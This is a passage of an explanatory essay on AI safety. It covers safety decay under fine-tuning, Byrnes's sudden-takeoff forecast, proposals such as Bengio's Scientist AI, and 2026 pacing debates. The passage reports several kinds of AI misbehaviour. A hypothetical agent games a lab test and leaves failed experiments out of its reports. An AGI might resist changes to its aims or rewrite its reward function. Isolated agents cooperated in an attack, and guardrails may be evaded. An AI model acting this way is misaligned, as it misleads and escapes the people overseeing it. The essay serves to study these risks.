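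Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained models on programming tasks the models had invented themselves. The models' safety, measured every 10 steps for 200 steps, declined steadily, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In one such model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that had learned computer use in a similar way stopped avoiding fraudulent websites.

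Developers can miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with the previous one. If every update removed 1% of a model's remaining refusals, no single update would look alarming, but about half the refusals would be gone after 70 updates.

Ordinary further training can weaken a model's safety even when people choose the data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a structural property of such training, because it happens even with harmless data. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer, and that as few as 100 malicious examples can undo much of that training. It also warns that the damage could accumulate as a model is adapted to one field after another, whereas earlier defenses dealt with only one adaptation.

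Other results are more encouraging. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested six existing methods for stopping AI from forgetting old skills while it learns new ones. It applied them to three small language models that were learning mathematics, programming or how to classify text as positive or negative. The methods preserved safe behavior even when some of the training data was harmful. The best method, DER, stores earlier examples with the model's original answers and trains the model to keep giving similar answers as it learns.

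The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models lost more of their safety when they learned a task after safety training than when they learned it before. This is a problem for any plan that relies mainly on early lessons, because later learning can weaken them. Minai's proposal avoids part of the problem by teaching values at every stage, but the AGI would keep learning after the last stage.

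These experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of its long-term aims. The successful methods also depend on developers controlling what the model learns and repeating earlier lessons. An AGI learning on its own in the world would have experiences that nobody had chosen or checked.

### Could people correct a system that keeps learning?

Continual learning could also help people fix an AI's mistakes. A model with fixed weights can repeat the same error in millions of conversations until its developer trains a new version. A system that keeps learning could stop after the first correction. Patel made a similar point about technology in general, saying that airplanes and the Linux operating system became much more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

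Byrnes accepts part of this argument. Developers of language models worry that a model will misapply its training in unfamiliar situations. In a brain-like AGI, the reward function would keep operating after release. If the AGI tried something new and the result was bad, it would receive less reward and learn not to do it again.

Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is actions that can't be undone, such as rewriting the reward function or building another AGI, because correction would come too late. The second is that the AGI might avoid experiences that would change its aims, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted. Correction also works only if the reward function detects the mistake. If it rewards the wrong thing, continual learning will make the AGI better at pursuing the wrong thing.

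Developers could save copies of the system as it learned and restore an earlier one if something went wrong. With the coding agent, they could delete its notes, since the underlying model hadn't changed. But if a company's AI had spent six months learning the business, restoring an earlier copy would erase much of what the AI had learned, so the company would have a reason to tolerate small faults. If thousands of copies had merged their learning, as Patel imagined, developers would also have to work out which experience had caused the fault and how far it had spread.

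## Could a new way of learning make progress sudden?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that a new learning method for brain-like AGI will go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. ("Foom" is slang for an explosive takeoff.) Developers would then have almost no chance to study weaker versions first, and people would have very little time to find a fault in the AI and restore an earlier copy. In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that the method was 5 to 25 years away.

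This is a minority view. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

### The brain as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes thinks intelligence comes from a fairly simple, general learning method, which he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly the same six layers, and he thinks they all learn in much the same way. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the African savanna.

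If Byrnes is right, neither people nor AI will have to adapt AGI to each new job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours without anyone redesigning their brain, and he expects a single AGI design to be just as adaptable. By contrast, economists often assume that people will do the adapting, and many AI researchers assume that AI will eventually do it.

He also expects training AGI to take very little computing power. He guesses that a system with the ability and speed of a person would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips and finish in a couple of weeks, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He thinks that by the time the method arrives, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level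 AGIs, an enormous compute overhang.

The brain shows that a machine can learn this way, but not how hard the method is to discover or how well it would run on computer chips. Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his own views about what the brain computes, and others who have studied the question disagree. One commenter argued that a single graphics card couldn't move data fast enough to match the brain, however many calculations it could do per second.

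### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. A team of 15 could finish that in two years or less. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario written by forecasters, in which the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years of research. A team of 15 would need more than 60,000 years to do one million person-years of work, so in that scenario huge numbers of AIs working as researchers have to do most of it.

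Both forecasts describe a fast takeoff, but for different reasons. In Bostrom's terms, AI 2027 assumes that improvements become much harder but that effort grows even faster. Byrnes assumes that improvements will be easy enough for a small team to make without help from AI. In his scenario, takeoff would be fast even without recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten it further.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be easy because the new method wouldn't imitate people. A language model gets close to human level quickly by copying what people have written, but then it has little left to copy. A brain-like AGI would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so it would struggle for a long time before it did anything useful. He can't think of an obstacle that would stop such a system at human level but not much earlier. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical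 language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't.

He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Developers of a brain-like AGI could likewise give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious or merge what its copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

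### Would weaker versions come first?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long argued for a gradual takeoff. On this view, if a far more powerful method existed and could earn a fortune, somebody would probably have already found it, or at least a worse version of it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had proved it by 2025, despite a $1 million prize, but he suggested that the proof might still turn out to be simple.

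A related objection is that developers could use speed, size and copying to make up for a weak early version. They would then already be using these advantages before AI reached human level, so the advantages wouldn't cause a jump after it. Byrnes replies that progress can be slow only if something slow limits it, and he doesn't see what that would be.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, replied in the comments that the first useful version of the new method would probably be very inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain, and that improving it would take years. He therefore expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a large cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He added that developers could also combine the new method with language models, so its benefits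 would appear gradually.

Byrnes doubts that such a combination would help. If someone says something Alice doesn't understand, she notices and asks what they mean. Making her repeat it automatically would probably hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that developers could find some other way to use human data, even if the brain's method couldn't use it.

Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to get from the level of weak players to that of champions. AlphaZero did it faster, but still improved by only about 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. A standard deviation here measures how widely human players differ in skill. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to one far above the world champion, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times as much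 computing power. Greenblatt expects slower progress for AI that is matching top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much computing power.

How long that takes depends on how many chips the first skilled system needs. If training always takes the same time and the method itself doesn't improve, the numbers are:

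| Chips needed to match a skilled person | Chips needed to go far beyond people, at AlphaZero's rate | Chips needed at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 to 3,000 | about 380,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 to 3 million | about 380 million |

Many companies could get 3,000 chips immediately. The largest AI developers could perhaps get 380,000, but nobody could soon put 380 million into one training run. Greenblatt's figures are therefore compatible with a sudden takeoff if Byrnes is right about hardware and a slow one if he is wrong, so the hardware estimate matters more than the comparison with Go.

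Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. The commenter thought developers might build an early AGI with a few of them and take a long time to discover the rest. Byrnes replied that he counts time only from when the new method can do impressive things that language models can't, and that by then developers would need to have found nearly all of the innovations.

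Suppose each of the 20 innovations takes 10 person-years. If the system becomes impressive after 18 of them, only 20 person-years of work remain, which is within Byrnes's range. If it becomes impressive after eight, 120 remain. As language models improve, a new method has to be better before it impresses anyone, so less work remains after that point. This makes Byrnes's forecast easier to fulfill, but also less dramatic, because the jump starts from a world that already has very capable AI.

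### What language models did in 2026

Language models might also reach superintelligence before anyone finds a new method. Byrnes answered in 2025 that they never would, and that everyone would find this out quite soon. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), Christiano warned on Patel's podcast in November that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continued.

Or language models might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes thought this unlikely and expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He added that he might not care if he was wrong, because he considered the dangers of AI built before the new method a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers were already working on.

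The forecast about productivity tools has held up poorly in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in the preceding six months, AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed four separate checks.

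Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that forecasters on Metaculus were predicting a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been predicting the 2040s as recently as July. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16. Alpöge gave Claude more credit than anyone would give a software tool like PyTorch, and wrote of guiding it to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

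But Claude didn't do it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that an AGI wouldn't have needed such guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This fits the tests of whole research projects, in which AI agents did the engineering well but pursued their ideas badly. Language models are now much more than the ordinary tools Byrnes predicted, but he has so far been right that they wouldn't be independent researchers.

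His example of the Riemann hypothesis holds up better. He wanted to show that a discovery can take a very long time even when people badly want it, and this proof took 167 years. It then arrived within weeks, almost without warning, which is how he expects the new learning method to arrive. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines, but Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). The shorter version is still very long, but the reduction gives some support to his suggestion that difficult discoveries can look simpler in hindsight.

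The same example weakens his claim that language models won't find the new method. If AI can help find an idea that mathematicians missed for more than a century, it might also help find missed ideas about learning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues that the techniques behind the proof should make AI good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams thinks this ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

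If Byrnes is right about hardware, new learning methods should be easy to test. Ten chips running for two weeks amount to 3,360 chip-hours, slightly more than Owen and Bye gave each model in their experiment. A company with 100,000 chips could try 10,000 such training runs at once. But somebody has to think of methods worth trying, and the models in that experiment were bad at it. Byrnes also expects the right method to do nothing impressive until it is nearly finished, so an early version might look like a failure.

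None of this refutes the central claim that a simple and far more powerful method exists, or shows that language models can do everything people can. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes wrote that these models don't have a certain ability to figure things out over long periods, "not now and not ever." He admitted he found it hard to turn this claim into concrete predictions, so it's difficult to say what would prove him wrong.

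Byrnes did suggest judging the mathematical results by how much new knowledge they add. AlphaZero built up a whole body of new knowledge about its games, whereas he thought the AI proofs published by the summer of 2026 added only a little to what mathematicians already knew. Experts could understand them quickly using familiar ideas. He wrote this before the Riemann proof, which mathematicians have only begun to study. His distinction will look weaker if they need years to learn new concepts from that proof, and stronger if it turns out to be a clever combination of existing theories.

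His clearest standard, which he gave in 2025, is that an AGI should be able to found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year without human intervention. A mathematical proof, however difficult, is a poor test of that ability because the goal never changes and a computer can check the result.

### What limits on data centers would miss

Most plans for slowing AI rely on leading language models needing an enormous number of chips to train. Governments can find large data centers and count the companies that own them. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. A rule for training runs at least as large as GPT-4's would not apply to one a thousand times smaller.

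The research that leads to the method would be even harder to control. Byrnes thinks it consists mostly of researchers testing small models and publishing the results. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing regulation is a waste of time. He still supports some measures aimed at large developers, but expects them to help only slightly.

Byrnes would like AGI to arrive later, but he worries that campaigns against language models, such as Pause AI, could make matters worse. Researchers working on alternatives can agree that language models are bad and offer their own method as the solution. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade regulators.

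That is an impression from someone who follows the field closely, and nobody has measured whether such campaigns move researchers or money from one method to another. Investors seem willing to fund other methods without them, since Silver's company raised its $1 billion while language models were still improving quickly. A strict limit on large training runs might have a stronger effect than any campaign, because it would give companies a direct financial reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

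Such a limit could still delay the new method. If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous versions will need large clusters, which the limit would cover. And if language models help discover the method, slowing their progress would postpone the discovery. A government that doesn't know which theory is right can't be sure whether limiting data centers would hasten or delay a sudden takeoff.

Developers who found the method could choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group was far ahead, kept the method secret and used its lead for testing, and even then he expects it to gain months at best. Secrecy would keep competitors from rushing to copy the method, but it would also prevent outside researchers from studying the danger or helping to reduce it.

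Help from AI would probably also come too late. Byrnes expects that by the time a brain-like AGI could contribute to alignment research, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than aligning it. He therefore wants researchers to work out its reward function and design safe ways to test it while the method still looks unimportant. They can start now by studying the brain.

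## Which other designs have been proposed as safer routes?

Byrnes wants researchers to work out a safe reward function before anyone discovers the brain's learning method. This is an example of differential development, or speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with great commercial value, but could influence how fast different technologies arrived and in what order. *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

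Suppose a dangerous design is eight years away and a safer one that does the same work is ten years away. If extra funding brings the safer design forward by three years, it arrives a year before the dangerous one. But if the same research speeds up the dangerous design equally, the dangerous one still comes first, and people have three fewer years to prepare.

Funders have to know in advance which design is safer. They can decide late if the designs share most of their research and developers can fix problems as they appear. If the safer design needs its own ideas and tools, they have to choose years earlier, when they know much less. Even a correct choice may not be enough, because a single developer who disagrees about the danger can still build the other design.

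### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wants to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only way to act would be to estimate how probable something is.

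One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on theories that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against any theory with a hidden goal, since the goal would take extra bits to describe.

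*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main requirements for training. First, the data must separate facts from claims. If a company writes that its drug is safe, a language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would learn only that the company made the claim, and would estimate separately whether the drug is safe. It could therefore learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it.

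The second requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a soccer player who predicts that his own team will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, so it couldn't improve its score by changing events. It would also keep no memory between questions.

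A true answer can still be dangerous, so the system would use a second estimate, of the risk of harm, to decide whether to release it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm. It compares the 30% with the risk if it gives no answer, finds the difference too large, and withholds the answer.

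Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by the size of their errors. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest, and C is the most that training could multiply it. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a predictor could cause a catastrophe only by making many false safety judgments that fit together. They expect C to be small because training does not reward such a pattern. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

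Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, ordinary mistakes or agents that people build from the predictor. If the data contain too little about some hazard, even a perfectly trained predictor could underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain a hidden goal that never appears in its written explanations, although they think it would be hard for such a goal to cause harm without producing detectable errors.

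Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' models. The full design is much further from completion. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method.

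### Designing a drug in two ways

Suppose a company wants a drug that slows a disease. It could give an AI agent this goal, a budget, access to laboratory robots and a score based on a lab test. The agent would plan the research, order chemicals, run experiments and decide what to try next. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* suggests anticipating how such systems will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. The company's agent might find a chemical that makes the test's dye glow without affecting the disease, or leave failed experiments out of its report.

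With Scientist AI, researchers would ask questions and do the experiments themselves. Suppose a certain protein is common in patients, and two theories about it are equally probable. If the protein causes the disease, blocking it has an 80% chance of slowing the disease in a cell test. If the protein is only a by-product, the chance is 20%. The researchers run the test and the disease slows. The probability that the protein is the cause rises to:

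(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

A test with a 90% chance of success under both theories would not help researchers tell which one is right. Scientist AI would favor experiments likely to reduce uncertainty, and a guardrail would screen out dangerous ones. After each experiment, researchers would add the result to the data and ask Scientist AI again.

Before giving the drug to patients, the researchers would ask about side effects. Suppose a theory that is 80% likely to be true predicts no liver damage, and another that is 20% likely to be true predicts damage in 40% of patients. The average risk, weighted by those probabilities, is 8%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report no risk. If the researchers had set a limit of 5%, they would stop the trial based on the average.

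| Step | Goal-seeking agent | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an experiment | The agent decides | The system suggests, and people decide |
| Carrying it out | The agent directs the robots | People do the work or direct the robots |
| Reporting the result | The agent reports on its own work | People record what happened |
| Using a flawed test | The agent can raise its score by exploiting the flaw | The system gets no reward for a good result |

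People using the agent have to notice a bad step and stop it, whereas with Scientist AI nothing happens until they take the step themselves. This gives them more control, but they could still approve a harmful experiment if they didn't understand it or if the prediction was wrong.

Using Scientist AI also takes longer. Suppose the search needs 50 rounds of experiments, and each round takes an agent one day but takes people using Scientist AI a week. The search would last 50 days with the agent and 350 with Scientist AI. If six years of clinical trials follow, the whole project takes only about 13% longer with Scientist AI. AI research needs no clinical trials, and many of its experiments run entirely on computers, so the same delay could make a project take seven times as long. Companies would therefore be most tempted to use agents in AI research, where self-improvement could get out of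 control.

### Services, tools and planners

Other proposals would still let AI act, but within limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggests replacing a single general agent with a large collection of AI services. For the drug, one service might search the scientific literature, another might propose molecules and a third might predict whether they were toxic. Each would have a limited task and budget and would stop when finished. Other services could develop new ones, so Drexler thinks the collection could eventually do everything a general agent could, including improving AI.

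Using a collection of specialized services gives up the convenience of one system that understands the whole project, and someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Specialized services are already common in science, but companies have mostly built their products on a few general models. The attack on Hugging Face showed that dividing up work may not keep systems apart, since agents that were meant to be isolated cooperated anyway. A collection of services would need stronger barriers between systems, or systems different enough that they were unlikely to share faults.

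Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a simpler rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would build tools that lack at least one of them. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot can be general and intelligent as long as it only answers questions.

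Tools like these exist and are useful, so Aguirre's proposal needs less new science than Scientist AI. But it would rule out an AI that does a whole employee's job without supervision, which many companies want to sell. The boundary is also hard to maintain because developers can add the missing property later, as they did when they turned chatbots into agents by giving them tools and training them on longer tasks.

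The London company Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. It wanted to build AI that reasons the way people do, in steps they can follow and check. For the drug, a system might have to explain each inference from the data to the chosen molecule, much as a careful chemist would. Conjecture hoped people could then use their knowledge of human thinking to predict what the system could do and where it would fail.

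Such a system couldn't use a method that nobody understood, however well it worked. It would lose some of AI's greatest strengths, and might never make discoveries that depend on reasoning unlike a person's. In 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for software built along these lines, but the company hasn't shown a system that matches the leading language models.

A more modest version of the same idea is to keep language models reasoning in words that people can read. Developers would give up some efficiency, because writing out each step takes time. This is the only one of these designs already used in the most advanced models, although monitoring such reasoning is becoming less reliable.

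Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, would let AI pursue goals, but only those its designers had built in, and within built-in limits. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that imagines several courses of action, predicts their results with a model of the world, gives each result a numerical penalty (a "cost") and chooses the action with the lowest penalty. Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife across a room in 20 seconds by passing close to a child, or in 30 seconds by going around. If the penalty is 1 for each second and 1,000 for passing close to a person with a knife, the robot goes around, because that route's total is 30 rather than 1,020.

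The robot would obey this limit however a user worded the request, which isn't true of a language model that has merely learned to refuse. But the limit works only if the robot correctly predicts where the child will be and if its designers thought of the danger. Designers can list the dangers of a kitchen knife, but trying to list those of a superintelligence would raise much the same problem as writing a reward function for brain-like AGI.

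The design is also slower, because the system has to compare possible plans before it acts. Parts of the design work on simple tasks. In 2025, Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data, and robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. This is still far from a general planner whose limits hold in every situation. LeCun later left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach.

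### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could undo much of the safety of an AI that only answers questions. It would repeatedly query the AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and include the result in the next query. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which did roughly this. It worked badly, but later models were much better at acting as agents.

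Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in their first paper on Scientist AI. They propose using another copy of the system to judge whether a question or an answer is too dangerous, and say that laws, security and treaties would also be necessary. If people built an agent from Scientist AI, its goal would appear in ordinary code that others could inspect, whereas a language model's goals may be hidden in its weights.

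*AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the consequences, and a separate program would allow the installation only if they fell within fixed limits. Independent checks would supplement the predictor in case it was wrong.

These checks have to cover the whole plan as well as each step. If a guardrail allows any action with less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent could take 200 actions that each carry a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is:

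1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A good guardrail would also consider what an action makes possible later, but that is much harder to predict.

The proponents' answers are fairly convincing for a company that wants to keep the guardrail, but they don't help against someone who steals the predictor and runs it without it. Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools have the same weakness, because a program can connect several services or keep giving a tool new tasks. LeCun's planner is already an agent, so someone misusing it would only have to change its goals or remove its limits.

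LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organization's current research and acknowledges that the safety argument doesn't yet cover them. Scientist AI may therefore be most useful as a trustworthy component of an agent, which is a smaller achievement than making agents unnecessary.

### Can a safer design compete?

A company that limits its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools because they can act without waiting for people and can choose what to learn and calculate next. The market has since moved toward agents, and OpenAI's researchers now use them heavily.

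Drexler argues that companies don't need a general agent to automate their work, and that limited services are easier to test and improve. This is plausible for routine jobs, where customers value predictable results, but less convincing for long projects with many surprises, where somebody has to keep revising the plan.

LeCun expects his planners to outcompete language models because he thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI. If he is right, developers could adopt his design without giving up capability. But competition could still favor planners with fewer limits, since a delivery robot allowed to pass closer to people would finish sooner.

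LawZero argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety in Scientist AI, because the training that makes predictions accurate also makes coordinated deception unlikely. Even if that is true, customers pay for more than accuracy. A company that wants an AI to run its laboratory overnight may prefer a less honest agent to a perfectly honest predictor that needs staff there to act on its predictions.

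Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of this competition, because companies could add it to the agents they already use. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the AI may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the richest developers, and its new public funding is less than a third of what David Silver's company raised in its first round.

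In the short term, LawZero can adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. This saves a lot of time and computing power, but the guardrail may keep faults the model learned from human text and rewards. A guardrail trained from scratch should be more trustworthy but will take longer. Bengio and colleagues want to work on both versions at once, so that at least one is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives. The sooner it arrives, the more people will have to rely on the less trustworthy, adapted version.

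Aguirre and Bengio both conclude that better designs won't be enough without restraints on the alternatives. Aguirre wants legal limits on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of the race, and hope that a safer source of AI's benefits would make coordination easier. Suppose unrestricted agents would bring a country benefits worth 10, and a safer design would bring 7. By agreeing to give up unrestricted agents, the country would lose 10 if it had no safer design, but only 3 if it had one. The safer design would give it less reason to break the agreement, but it could still gain 3 by cheating, and more if the agents also gave it power over its rivals.

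## How could companies or a single country slow down?

A company can delay its own models without anyone's agreement, and a government can slow every developer in its territory without a treaty. Both steps could begin sooner than a global agreement, but they would not bind the rest of the world.

Most recent proposals are for pacing AI development rather than halting it. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time to make each model safe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it may be good to start with rules in one country and then expand them into international coordination.

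Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months, but researchers need six months to study one. A one-year halt would give them 12 extra months with the current generation, then leave them two months short on every later one. Pacing would stretch each generation to six months, adding the same 12 months over six generations.

### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for an immediate slowdown. The list of signatories later grew to 1,386 people, including Amodei, Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

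Some signatories added personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that pacing would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

In September, Pachocki said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). If he is right, every lab has a safety reason to slow down voluntarily, even if its rivals don't.

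### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

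This step comes first because the others depend on it. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. An outsider who tests only released models can't see what a company is training or how it uses its unreleased models. But an evaluator who finds a violation can't stop it without legal powers, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic show that a company can still keep much of the evidence from the public.

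Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements tend to harm customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

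NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks challenged the companies to go ahead and slow down without permission. That is a fair reply to a company that wants to slow down alone, but it doesn't help companies that will slow down only if their competitors promise to do the same, because that promise creates the legal risk.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Amodei doesn't insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

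### The response from Washington

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the companies' fears "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

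Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Trump's objection can't apply to the same rules, because he found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them.

The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for some rules than for others. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. A limit on the most capable models would have the opposite effect, because it would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. Smaller companies still have some reason to worry. In August, the largest developers met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its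 AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

Sacks suggested that the companies have another selfish motive, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If they wanted a slowdown mainly for that reason, they might also want a law that shielded them from such lawsuits. But in a passage of the November essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect companies from liability and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Even if a company wants a slowdown for selfish reasons, the slowdown could also benefit everyone else.

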